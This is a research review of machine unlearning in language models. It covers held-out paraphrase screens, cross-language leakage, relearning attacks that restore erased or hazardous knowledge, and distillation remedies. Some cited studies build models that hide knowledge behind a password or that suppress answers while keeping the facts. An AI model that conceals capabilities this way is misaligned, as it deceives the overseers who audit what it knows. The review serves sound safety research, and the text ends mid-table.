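Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested whether a match on familiar questions carries over to new ones. They made up facts about invented names, so a model could learn a fact only by training on it. They used nine open models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, SmolLM and OLMo), the largest with 1.7 billion parameters.

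Each model trained on four forget facts and four retain facts, in three phrasings each, mixed with ordinary Wikipedia text. The matched reference trained on the same data stream without the forget facts. Nine models with five random seeds each gave 45 model-seed combinations, which the researchers call cells. They applied several unlearning methods with various settings to produce 820 unlearned candidates, 16 or 20 per cell.

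Restoring the checkpoint from before the models learned the forget facts also erased the retain facts, so it was not an easy way to unlearn the forget facts. It would have worked perfectly if the models had learned only the forget facts in that training. The average loss on the retain facts was 6.6 nats for the checkpoint and 2.4 for the matched reference.

One of the methods, KL reversion, gets around this by using two teachers:

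L(θ) = [divergence between the student and the earlier checkpoint on forget prompts] + w · [divergence between the student and the original model on retain prompts]

Suppose the forget set teaches that someone called Tavrin lives in a town called Oskel. On the prompt "Tavrin lives in", the student learns to copy the checkpoint, which never saw that fact and can only guess. On prompts about the retain facts, the student copies the original model, which learned them. The checkpoint didn't learn the retain facts either, but this does no direct harm because the student never copies it on those prompts.

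Task-vector negation works on the weights instead. The researchers trained a separate copy of the checkpoint on the forget facts alone, measured how its weights changed, and subtracted a multiple of that change from the original checkpoint's weights. For a third method, they trained a mask that set selected weights in one part of the network to zero. They could use it only on the Qwen, SmolLM and OLMo models, which have that part. The last two methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each with an added loss on the retain set.

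KL reversion and task-vector negation looked much better than gradient ascent and NPO on the phrasings used in training. Their average KL divergence from the matched reference was about 2 to 4, compared with 5 to 7 for gradient ascent and NPO, even after Yang and Yeung tried 32 combinations of settings for those two.

### Results on held-out paraphrases

Held-out paraphrases reword the forget facts in ways that appeared in neither training nor unlearning. Candidates that passed the comparison on trained phrasings had an average loss on these paraphrases 2.82 nats below the level for facts the model had never learned (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16).

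For an answer of one token, a loss 2.82 nats lower means the correct answer is about 17 times as probable. No text outside the forget set mentions Tavrin, so nothing in the training data of a model that never saw that set would make Oskel a more probable answer than any other invented town. If an unlearned model does assign Oskel a higher probability, the difference must come from the forget data. With facts about real people, the same low loss could come from a good guess based on retained text.

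Models that had kept the knowledge therefore scored well in the comparison on trained phrasings. KL reversion, gradient ascent and NPO all work by changing a loss on particular phrasings, and between 77% and 87% of the candidates from these methods failed a test for leftover knowledge on held-out paraphrases. KL reversion had a clean teacher and a fixed target, but it still failed because it applied them only to the phrasings in its loss.

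The mask and task-vector negation generalised better across phrasings, plausibly because they remove or reverse changes to weights that several phrasings share. But they also damaged the retain facts, which depend on some of the same weights.

### How the screen works

The test that these candidates failed, which Yang and Yeung call a screen, does not need a retrained model. For each candidate, it works as follows:

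1. Measure the candidate's loss on held-out paraphrases of each forget fact, and subtract the earlier checkpoint's loss on the same paraphrases.
2. Do the same for 16 other invented facts of the same type, which no model ever trained on.
3. Use a rank test to check whether the changes for the forget facts are lower than the changes for the unseen ones.

Subtracting the checkpoint's loss corrects for some names being harder to predict than others, and comparing the result with unseen facts corrects for general damage from unlearning. Suppose the checkpoint's loss is 9.0 nats on every fact, and unlearning has damaged the candidate so that its loss on unseen facts is 10.0. If the candidate's loss on the Tavrin fact is 9.3, that is 0.7 nats lower than on unseen facts, which is a sign that some knowledge remains. A comparison with the checkpoint alone would suggest that the candidate had forgotten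 the fact, because 9.3 is higher than the checkpoint's 9.0.

The screen can reject candidates only if it uses enough unseen facts. Because it tests up to 20 candidates per cell, it needs a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to start rejecting them. With four forget facts and 16 unseen ones, there are 4,845 ways to choose which four of the twenty have the lowest values. If all four forget facts come lowest, the p-value is 1/4,845, or about 0.0002. With only four unseen facts, there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.014, so the screen could not have rejected any candidate, however much forget-set knowledge it retained. With 16 unseen facts, the screen rejected 498 of the 820 candidates.

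Yang and Yeung also checked the screen on models whose status they already knew, using paraphrases set aside for this purpose. The screen rejected the original model in all 45 cells and accepted the matched reference in 44.

Passing the screen is much weaker evidence than failing it. A candidate fails only if its losses are too low, so one that has badly overshot will pass. With four forget facts, the screen can also miss small amounts of remaining knowledge. After allowing for the typical difference between two retrained models, the researchers found that only 28% of the 322 candidates that passed were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

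The results also apply only to models from which someone has honestly tried to remove the knowledge. Yang and Yeung built models to suppress the answers while keeping the knowledge, and some of them passed every output test.

### Retraining noise and fixed thresholds

Yang and Yeung rebuilt the matched reference three times for one cell in each family to find out how close a match to expect from a candidate. They compared the rebuilt models fact by fact on held-out paraphrases and took the 90th percentile of the gaps. Across the five families, this threshold had a median of 0.93 nats and ranged from 0.82 to 2.92. A difference between a candidate and the reference that falls below the threshold could be due to chance.

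Qwen was the noisiest family, with a gap of 2.92 nats, slightly larger than the main finding of 2.82. The finding still stands because 2.82 is an average over 948 measurements, while 2.92 describes differences on single facts, which partly cancel in an average. But a single Qwen candidate can be a few nats from the reference on a fact even if nothing is wrong with the candidate. Three rebuilt models per family are also very few for estimating noise, whereas KLoM compares 100 retrained image classifiers with 100 unlearned ones.

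The researchers originally planned to certify a candidate if it passed the screen and stayed within two fixed limits. Its loss on the retain facts could be no more than 0.5 nats. In a round-trip test, they trained the candidate on the forget facts again, after which its outputs on retained and general text could diverge from the original model's by no more than 0.5. Only three of the 820 candidates met all the conditions.

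The matched reference did hardly any better, and passed everything in just one of the 45 cells. It failed because the limits were unrealistic:

- **Retain facts:** the original model itself had a median loss of 1.20 nats on them, and met the limit in only four cells. These small models had never learned the facts well enough.
- **Round trip:** more training on the forget facts changes any model's other outputs. When the original model went through the same procedure, the median divergence from its earlier self was 0.92, and in most families the divergence grew with the number of training steps.

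A developer who had tested only unlearned models would have concluded that nearly all the methods had failed. Running the same tests on the reference model showed that the limits were wrong.

Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed limits with ones based on the reference and the original model, and allowed for each family's retraining noise. They also required the candidate's loss on the forget facts to be close to the reference's, which excludes overshooting. Under these criteria, 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 cells. The mask had the highest success rate, at 16%. Task-vector negation, gradient ascent and NPO each had a rate of 4%, and no KL-reversion candidate passed.

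The count of 38 passing candidates depends heavily on the noise allowance. Of these, 29 came from Qwen models, which had the widest allowance, and only four candidates passed when the researchers applied the smallest allowance to every model family.

In those 15 cells, the candidate that best matched the reference on trained phrasings was on average 5.17 nats away from it on held-out paraphrases. The candidate chosen under the new standard was 0.80 nats away. The 0.80 figure is low partly because the new standard selects for closeness on held-out paraphrases, as the researchers acknowledge. The 5.17 figure isn't affected by that selection, so it is more direct evidence against relying on trained phrasings.

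### Facts that a clean model can guess

The screen assumes that a clean model would know as little about the forget facts as about any unseen fact. That holds for Tavrin and Oskel but not for the fictitious authors in TOFU, because the retain set contains many similar biographies. A model can learn from these the usual form of an answer and the kinds of detail to expect. On Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters), the retrained model's loss on forget answers was about 0.5 to 2 nats, while the loss on the unseen questions that the screen used for comparison was about 8.

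The screen required 8 nats, which no candidate could reach without going far past the retrained model, so it rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs. It would also reject a perfect match. Yang and Yeung prove, under strong assumptions, that someone without the reference can reliably choose an adequate candidate only if they can work out the reference's loss on the forget facts from what they can observe. If the retain set lets a clean model infer the forget facts, they can't get that loss from unseen facts of the same type.

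A developer can at least check for this problem in advance. Yang and Yeung put the supporting evidence for a fact into the earlier checkpoint's prompt and compared its loss with the original model's. If the checkpoint then predicts the answer about as well as the original model, a retrained model could probably infer it too. In experiments that controlled how much of each fact the retain set implied, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the reference and original models.

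On TOFU, KL reversion came much closer to the retrained model than gradient ascent and NPO did, with a divergence of about 0.1 compared with 0.7 to 1.2. The researchers treat this as support for their earlier comparison of the methods. But the result relies on the kind of measure that had been misleading on the invented facts, so it is weak evidence of how the model would answer reworded prompts.

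### Other wordings, scripts and languages

Larger models show the same weakness. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Aya models with about three to four billion parameters on TOFU, in 27 languages for each family, and trained a clean reference for each model. They then unlearned each model in the language it had learned the facts in, stopping once the probability of the forgotten answers had moved at least 95% of the way from the original model's level to the reference's. They tested the result in 173 other combinations of language and script.

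SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and RMU changes the network's internal representation of the forget text. The table's figures are percentages of the gap between the original model and the reference, except in the third column, which shows a share of languages.

| Method | Gap closed, trained language | Gap closed, other languages | Other languages with at least 90% closed | Gap left in worst language |
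|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |

RMU matched the reference almost exactly in the trained language, but it left three quarters of the gap in the worst of the other languages. GradDiff overshot the reference in the other languages on average, at 110.5%, but it left a quarter of the gap in one of them.

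An unlearned model can still give the correct answer when the question is written in a different script. In one example, Skow and colleagues unlearned a fact using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer to one such question fell from 0.54 to less than 0.001, but for the same question in the normal Hindi script, it fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Wording within a language also mattered. After unlearning, the correct answer had a probability of 0.62 for an English question beginning "What is the full name" and 0.83 for a version beginning "Tell me the full name".

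Training on more phrasings is an obvious response, but when the researchers unlearned in every language they tested, the models lost more of the facts they were meant to keep and wrote worse in several languages. A careful choice of three languages left 8% to 27% less of the knowledge in the other languages than the average choice of three did, so a good deal still remained.

Methods that edit the weights directly can also pass on the tested prompts and fail on others. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) used a method that finds and removes the part of a Llama 3 model's weights associated with the forget facts. After unlearning in English, the model passed TOFU's forget-quality test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it on the same facts in the usual Hindi script. Removing the part of the weights that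 the languages shared caused forgetting in all of them, while removing a part specific to one language mostly affected that language.

### How far the evidence reaches

All of these experiments taught models invented facts shortly before unlearning them. This makes it possible to train a reference model that never saw those facts, and it lets Yang and Yeung be sure that a correct answer is not a guess. But Lizzo and Heck caution that a model may represent facts from its original training differently from fictional ones learned in fine-tuning. A real fact may also appear in thousands of documents, in many phrasings and languages. These experiments can't settle whether that repetition links the phrasings more closely, so that unlearning one affects the rest, or gives the model more separate ways to reach the answer.

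The 2.82-nat figure comes from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and from four forget facts at a time, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a large commercial model. There is better evidence that the effect exists, since Skow and colleagues found it with other methods, other facts and models about twice as large. A developer who reports a match only on trained prompts has therefore not ruled out the effect.

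## Does a model with matching outputs still hold the knowledge in its weights?

The students that failed on new wordings had trained on only a few phrasings. One remedy is to match a clean teacher on the whole range of text the original model learned from. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* did this with small language models until the students' outputs were almost identical to the teacher's. The researchers then tested relearning by fine-tuning each model on forget data and recording how fast the ability returned. The speed depended heavily on the student's starting weights.

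This matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune them.

### Two students of one clean teacher

The paper's "reference model" is the original model in the terms used here.

The researchers trained small versions of Gemma 2, a Google language model, from scratch on two tasks:

- **Language:** the original model, with 100 million parameters, learned from about two billion tokens, half English and half Korean. The clean teacher learned from about a billion tokens of English. Korean was the ability to forget.
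- **Arithmetic:** the original model, with 300 million parameters, learned all four operations from equations and short word problems, mixed with English text. The clean teacher learned only addition and subtraction, so multiplication and division were the abilities to forget.

In each task, two students learned to match the clean teacher, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both trained on the kinds of text the original model had seen, including the Korean or the multiplication and division. Both students' KL divergence from the teacher fell almost to zero.

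The relearning test lasted 500 steps and used about eight million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the Korean in the original model's training data. For arithmetic, it used about two million tokens. The researchers tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each point to represent a well-tuned attack.

The student with the original weights regained the forgotten abilities much faster than the student that started from random weights. The latter learned them at roughly the same rate as the clean teacher. The comparison with the teacher is essential because 500 steps can teach a model a good deal that it never knew. In the arithmetic task, even the clean teacher reached 50% during the attack.

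Both students had the same teacher, loss and data, and ended with nearly the same outputs. The gap therefore came from their starting weights, and a bad target or a narrow set of prompts can't explain it.

### How equal outputs can hide unequal weights

A made-up network with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. For an input x, it outputs a · b · x. Training on all the data gave it a = 0.5 and b = 2, so it outputs x. A clean network has a = 0 and b = 0.1, so it always outputs zero.

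Suppose a developer trains the first network to output zero as well. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps b² − a² constant, here at 3.75, so training ends with a = 0 and b ≈ 1.94. The two networks now give the same output for every input. But when someone trains them to output x again, the output initially changes at a rate proportional to a² + b². This sum is 3.75 for the unlearned network and 0.01 for the clean one, so the unlearned network starts relearning 375 times as fast.

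Matching changed b very little because the error disappeared as soon as a reached zero. Stopping updates at the target keeps the student from overshooting, but it also leaves some of what the original training built.

The lead author gives a similar explanation for real networks in a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Most unlearning methods change the weights only slightly, so fine-tuning can lower the loss most easily by reconnecting the structure that remains.

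### Distilling into a fresh network

A developer who wants to get rid of the old starting weights can train a new network on the unlearned model's outputs. The researchers call this Unlearn-and-Distill:

1. Suppress the unwanted ability in the original model with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Use the suppressed model as the teacher for a student with random weights, on the same kind of data as the original training.

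The teacher's outputs don't show the suppressed ability, so learning from them doesn't train the student to build the structure behind it. This holds even if the teacher doesn't behave like a model that never saw the forget data. The researchers tried suppressing the ability with GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which makes the model as uncertain as possible on forget text. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4 nats and the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. GradDiff raised the Korean loss to 35 nats. These teachers don't imitate a model retrained without the forget data, so a student's robustness to relearning isn't evidence that it matches one.

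With all three methods, the new student resisted relearning more than the suppressed model did, and in some cases nearly as much as a model retrained without the forget data. The weakest case was RMU on arithmetic, where suppression had worked badly. At its mildest setting, RMU still left 23% accuracy on multiplication and division, and stronger settings seriously damaged addition and subtraction. If the teacher's outputs still show some of the ability, the student can learn it from them.

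A teacher that has not been suppressed can pass on the forget knowledge even when the forget data is removed from the distillation set. In a blog discussion of the paper, one of the researchers gives the example of a company with two data centres, one in a secret location. After "the company's data centre is in", a teacher that knows both locations will give both a high probability, even if the training sentence goes on to name the public one, so the student learns the secret from a harmless sentence. Filtering the distillation data failed in a preliminary experiment on simple stories, where forget and retain text had similar contexts. It worked for Korean and English, which rarely share a context.

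Full distillation took about as many training steps as retraining, but it doesn't require a developer to find every piece of forget data in the training set. In the language task, suppression needed labels for only about 0.01% of the data.

### UNDO

To reduce the compute, the researchers damaged the suppressed model's weights partway instead of replacing them. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), gives the student the starting weights

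θ = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

N is a set of random weights like those that normally initialize a new network, α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0, the student starts as the suppressed model, and with α = β = 1, it starts as a fresh network. The student then learns from the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on retained abilities or completes one full pass through the original training data.

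The researchers used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 for their main comparisons. These settings shrink every weight to 40% of its value and add noise at 6% of the usual starting size, so most of the damage comes from shrinking. Changing β usually made little difference.

They scored robustness by how far UNDO moved the result of a relearning attack from the suppressed model's towards the retrained model's:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_retrained − P_suppressed)

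Here P is performance on the forget task after the attack. If the attack brought the suppressed model to 90% accuracy, the UNDO model to 70% and the retrained model to 50%, robustness would be 0.5.

Robustness rose with compute, roughly linearly for the language task. At the strongest setting, UNDO was about as robust as retraining and used 60% to 80% of the compute. With α = 0.6, it also balanced forgetting and retained ability better than the other methods tested, including UNDIAL and two methods designed to resist relearning.

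Those savings are modest. In the blog discussion, one commenter pointed out that a robustness of 0.5 takes around 30% of the compute for training from scratch, and called this "brutally expensive". The researchers replied that the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. They were surprised that distillation took as long as retraining. They suspected that they had trained the original models too briefly, which would understate the compute that retraining needs, or that a different distillation loss setting would have been faster.

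Damaging the weights more doesn't always make relearning harder. UNDO shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, whether or not the forgotten ability depends on them. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the total distance a model's weights move poorly predicts its resistance to relearning. A large change can fall mainly on weights that the retained abilities need, while a smaller one can be effective if it targets weights that matter for the forget set. The UNDO researchers also consider targeted noise promising, but they expect it to suit isolated facts better than broad abilities spread over much of the network.

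### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

The researchers also applied UNDO to the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. UNDO slowed relearning in every setup, under attacks that varied the data, the question format and the learning rate.

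UNDO also lowered the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 4.9 percentage points on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between robust forgetting and general ability, so UNDO lost the clear lead it had in the small experiments. The researchers had to use a mild setting, α = 0.25 with no noise, because their distillation could not repair more damage. The original model's MMLU accuracy was 55%. After distillation, accuracy was 49% at α = 0.25, 37% at α = 0.35 and 25% at α = 0.6, which is what guessing among four answers would get.

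They attribute the result to too little training. Google trained the model on two trillion tokens, and they distilled on 300 million, or 0.015% as many. In the small experiments, recovering from α = 0.6 had taken about 35% of the training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. A company with the original data and enough compute might do much better, but this experiment doesn't show that it would. The experiment also had no retrained model for comparison, so nobody knows how fast a Gemma that never saw the forget data would have learned the same material.

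### Looking inside the network

Relearning tests probe the weights indirectly. Some researchers instead compare the internal representations of an unlearned model with those of a retrained one.

Removing a class from an image classifier's outputs without changing its representations is easy. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports a test in which only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier was fine-tuned on retained images. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero, as it does in a model retrained without that class, and accuracy on the other classes was about 93%, compared with 95% for the retrained model. Yet all the earlier layers were unchanged from the original model.

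*RULER* looks for subtler traces. It records the activity of the last layer before the output as a vector for each training record, and measures the cosine similarity between the unlearned model's vector and the retrained model's. Its main score is

M₂ = [average similarity over forget records] − [median similarity over retained records]

A score of zero means the unlearned and retrained models agree about as much on the forgotten records as on the retained ones. A negative score means they agree less on the forgotten records.

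The researchers calculated M₂ for small networks trained on ten tabular datasets, such as medical and banking records. Bad Teacher, which copies an untrained network's answers on forget records, passed their output tests, including a membership inference attack whose accuracy was close to chance on average. But its M₂ was negative on all ten datasets at every forget set size.

| Share of data forgotten | M₂, Bad Teacher | M₂, SCRUB |
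|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.0031 | −0.0012 |
| 5% | −0.0037 | −0.0012 |
| 10% | −0.0048 | −0.0021 |

The differences are statistically significant but tiny on a scale where identical directions score 1. They also depend on how the researchers set up the comparison. For SCRUB and three other methods, using the mean of the retained records instead of the median left only 3 of 12 results significant. Training in small batches, as most developers do, reversed the sign of the difference for three of the four methods. This version of Bad Teacher had no competent teacher, so its loss pulled the student partly towards the untrained network even on retained records. The researchers do not claim that anyone could exploit these differences through a classifier's outputs.

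The signal was much larger in a network trained to classify gender from photographs of 158 people. A second score, M₄, needs no retrained model. It ranks how closely each forget image resembles its nearest retained image, compared with how closely retained images resemble each other. The expected score for a forgotten image is 0.5. When the forget set was all the photographs of certain people, making up 1% of the data, the original model scored 0.94. No unlearning method brought the score back to 0.5, and SCRUB lowered it too far, to 0.24. But on the tabular data, retrained models often deviated from 0.5 about as much as unlearned ones did, so a score far from 0.5 doesn't by itself prove that knowledge remains.

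### Stored knowledge or a head start?

The two-weight network shows why fast relearning is hard to interpret. Its large value of b lets it relearn the output x quickly, but it would learn the opposite output, −x, just as quickly. If the original answer had been −x, with a = −0.5 and b = 2, unlearning would have ended at the same weights. No one could tell from those weights which answer the network used to give, so the network no longer stores that answer, even though it can relearn it quickly.

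Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal this way. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If an unlearning method has removed the fact, the resulting weights should not differ predictably from what they would have been had the answer been 1949. By that definition, the two-weight network has lost its answer completely, even though it fails a relearning test badly.

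They also object that relearning time has no reliable baseline. If a model recovers after 50 steps, that number alone can't show whether the knowledge was hidden or the model learned it anew. Their test avoids the problem by never training on the facts it scores:

1. Choose facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts.
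4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Fine-tuning can't teach the model the held-out facts, so if it answers questions about them correctly, they were still in the weights. Deeb and Roger ran this test mainly on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, with gradient difference (GradDiff), RMU and training on wrong answers. For facts from the original training, accuracy on the held-out questions returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. This is strong evidence of stored knowledge, but none of the three methods trains the model to match a clean reference, and nobody appears to have run the test on a model trained that way. Deeb and Roger also warn that testing on facts taught in a separate fine-tuning stage, as in TOFU, can make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from the original training.

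Other results also suggest that knowledge stays in the weights after ordinary unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that after gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, forgotten answers return mainly when the new training text has a similar sentence structure to the forget data, and that sharing its topic matters less. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), fine-tuning on unrelated logical clauses could restore a clause that a network had unlearned. The weights consistently moved along the same line as in the earlier erasure, which random drift would not explain.

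Testing on held-out facts is of little use for skills such as Korean or multiplication, because learning part of a skill helps with the rest. A better control for a skill is a model that learned and lost a different one. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, used this control on speech recognition models with 109 million parameters to study how adopted children lose their first language. They trained models on German, then switched to French until the models could no longer recognise German. When training on German resumed, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and 12.8% fewer than models that had learned English before French. Most of the advantage was therefore specific to German. Much of it disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had not been trained on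 German, so the models had probably retained low-level knowledge of sounds rather than words or grammar.

The Korean experiment compared only two starting points. The student with the original weights had also trained for longer, because it went through the original training before matching the teacher. A third student could start from a model trained on English and Japanese, then match the same English teacher. If it learned Korean as fast as the student with the original weights, the advantage would come from general experience with a second language. If it learned more slowly, the original weights would contain something specific to Korean. The existing result shows that matching outputs doesn't remove the advantage of having trained on the forget data, but it doesn't show how much of that advantage comes from knowledge of Korean stored in the weights.

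Image classifiers raise the same problem. *Source-Free Class Relearning* tries to restore a forgotten class without any images. It feeds random vectors into the classifier's last layer, labels the ones the classifier is least sure about as the forgotten class, and retrains that layer. Several unlearned models regained the class, but reference models that never saw the class can also learn it this way, because features learned from other classes may already separate it. The researchers therefore subtract the reference model's score. After this correction, only some unlearning methods left the class more recoverable than it was in the reference model.

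The same comparison can also reveal overshooting, where an unlearned model resists relearning more than the retrained model does. *UNO* (2025) gave unlearned image generators 50 training steps on 20 examples of a forgotten class. On handwritten digits, all of them then produced fewer images of the class than a retrained generator did after the same training, but on photographs of faces, all of them produced more. These results come from one run per model.

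### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with two students and one clean teacher on a large language model. It requires training two models from scratch, one on all the data and one without the forget data, followed by two long distillation runs. Studies of larger models each cover part of the experiment.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested relearning on models with six and seven billion parameters. In one experiment, gradient ascent combined with a KL term on the retain set lowered accuracy on forget data from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%. One round of fine-tuning on the forget set brought it back to about 77%, and the model's internal representations had stayed largely intact. This resembles the pattern in the small experiments, but the fine-tuning used the forget data itself and the study had no clean model for comparison,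 so some of the recovery could be new learning. Fine-tuning on retained or unrelated text also restored performance, though more slowly, and new learning is a less likely explanation for that recovery.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed hazardous material from the training data of language models with more than a billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on that material. They resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, far more than the 500 steps and eight million tokens of the Korean test. So a model that never learned the material can be slow to acquire it at this scale too. The study did not train an ordinary model to match the filtered one's outputs, so it does not show whether the starting weights matter as much in large models.

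Some evidence suggests that models with the same score on forget questions can differ in how well they resist relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares pairs of unlearned models with almost identical forget accuracy and similar loss on ordinary text. In each pair, one model's training also targeted the less prominent components of its internal representations. After fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts, that model recovered fewer of the forgotten facts left out of the fine-tuning. Here too, the scores before the attack did not predict how much knowledge the models would recover, although forget accuracy is a much cruder measure than a match with a clean teacher's probabilities.

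## Can an observer still tell that something was removed?

An observer may look for signs of the unlearning itself, rather than for leftover knowledge as in relearning tests. These signs can reveal that a model once held something sensitive that someone wanted removed. How much the observer can find out depends on whether they have only the model's answers, its weights, an older copy as well, or everything the developer has. Closely matching a reference model that never saw the forget data should help hide the unlearning from an observer who has only the answers, but not from one who also has the original model.

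### Answers from the unlearned model

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to distinguish unlearned language models from their originals. They asked both the same questions, some about the hazardous topics in WMDP that the unlearned models had been trained to forget, and some from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The classifier's input was either the text of the answers or the final-layer activations, just before the model turns them into token scores. It was right more than 90% of the time even on questions unrelated to the forget set.

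That accuracy does not hold for every model when the observer sees only text. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a table of published results, lists accuracies of 96% for a Yi model (34 billion parameters), 79% for a Llama model (8 billion), 77% for a Qwen model (14 billion) and 54% for Zephyr (7 billion). Guessing would give 50%. Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models, although the Llama model in this table scores slightly higher than the larger Qwen model.

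Chen and colleagues tested two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, neither of which trains the model to match a clean reference. Their classifier learned to separate unlearned models from their originals, not from retrained models. Any further training changes a model a little, so the classifier might also flag a retrained model, or one that the developer had updated for some other reason. A fairer test of matching would be whether a classifier can distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones.

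Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, raise a different objection, that the classifier may be detecting general damage to the model rather than anything specific to unlearning. They studied models whose knowledge of a topic, such as athletes or wars, stays hidden unless the user supplies a password. Some of the models were trained to hide it with methods borrowed from unlearning, while others just had an instruction in their prompt. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the models with hidden knowledge by their short stories, which were unrelated to the hidden topic.

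The classifier was right 98% of the time for the trained models and 63% for the prompted ones. The trained models also wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, averaging 228 different three-word sequences per story compared with 314 for the prompted models. This suggests that damage accounts for much of the signal, but not all of it, because the classifier could sometimes detect prompted models of around eight billion parameters that showed no such damage. It did no better than chance on prompted versions of Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Those results do not contradict Chen and colleagues' finding about larger models, because trained models remained easy to detect at every size tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

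If observers detect unlearning mainly through the damage it causes, a method that leaves answers to unrelated questions unchanged should be harder to detect. DUET trains a student to copy a prompted model. In these experiments, training left clear traces, but prompting left few. It seems that no one has published a test of such a classifier on DUET or on a language model that matches a clean reference.

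An observer who can guess what the developer removed can detect the removal more easily by asking about it directly. Tiwary and colleagues compared answers about forgotten TOFU authors with answers to the same questions about invented authors that the model had never seen. Their attack ranks the answers by how odd they look, using signs such as refusal-like wording or repetition. Checking for signs of refusal, such as negations, was enough to detect a model trained to say "I don't know". The chance that an answer about a forgotten author looked more like a refusal than one about an invented author was 61% for a model with one billion parameters, 73% with three billion and 88% with eight billion. Models unlearned with GradDiff often fell into loops, and repetition alone identified the forgotten authors with an AUC above 97%.

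A retrained model passed this test at all three sizes, with an AUC statistically indistinguishable from 50%. It had learned about neither group of authors, so it responded to both in the same way. A student that closely matched its answers would pass for the same reason, but one that learned to refuse only on the forget set would be detectable.

### Which item did the developer remove?

*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the observer already knows a model has unlearned something and wants to find out what. In its test, called FUMA, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has unlearned a single question and its answer, and the observer must pick that question out of five. The table shows how often different kinds of evidence led to the right choice, averaged over about a hundred models.

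| Evidence | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 20.0 |
| The model's answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5 |
| Loss on each question | 19.8 |
| Lowest loss over several sampled answers | 22.7 |
| Change in loss since the original model | 49.3 |
| Size of the gradients | 40.5 |
| Gradients in the adapter relative to the other weights | 99.0 |

The model's answers and losses were almost useless on their own. A high loss may mean only that a question is hard, and the observer can correct for this only by subtracting the original model's loss on the same question. An observer with the weights can do much better by computing the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss would respond to small changes in the weights. After hundreds of passes over one item, the loss around that item is unusually steep.

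The 99% figure depends on how the developer unlearned the data. Deepak and colleagues trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, so the observer could see where the changes were. Using only the gradients in the other weights, the observer was right 33% of the time. With the adapter available, it was still right 98% of the time with a thousand candidates. In a test on facts about real public figures, the observer narrowed down the person first and then the question, and found the right question out of 2,878 for 90% of the models.

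None of the four unlearning methods the researchers considered trains the model to match a clean reference. They used GradDiff for their main experiments, and with it, longer unlearning made the removed item stand out more. Matching might weaken this signal because its updates stop once the outputs match the reference, but models with equal outputs can still have different gradients. In the two-weight network used earlier to explain relearning, the unlearned and clean versions both output zero for every input, yet the gradient of the output is about 19 times as large in the unlearned one.

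### Comparing the model before and after

An observer who has both the original model and its replacement can look at what changed. People often keep old copies of models with public weights, and someone who uses a model through a company's interface may have saved its earlier output probabilities.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, later published as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, tested this comparison on models that were perfectly unlearned by the usual standard. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model on a dataset, then started again from the pretrained model and left out 10% of the data, so the second model never saw this forget set. They assumed the observer knew the start of each forgotten text, such as the question or a patient's name, and measured how much of the rest the observer could recover. Their measure, overlap, is the share of the correct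 text that the recovered text reproduces in the right order, from 0 to 1.

| Forgotten data | Measure | Later model | Earlier model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | Overlap | 0.437 | 0.566 | 0.643 |
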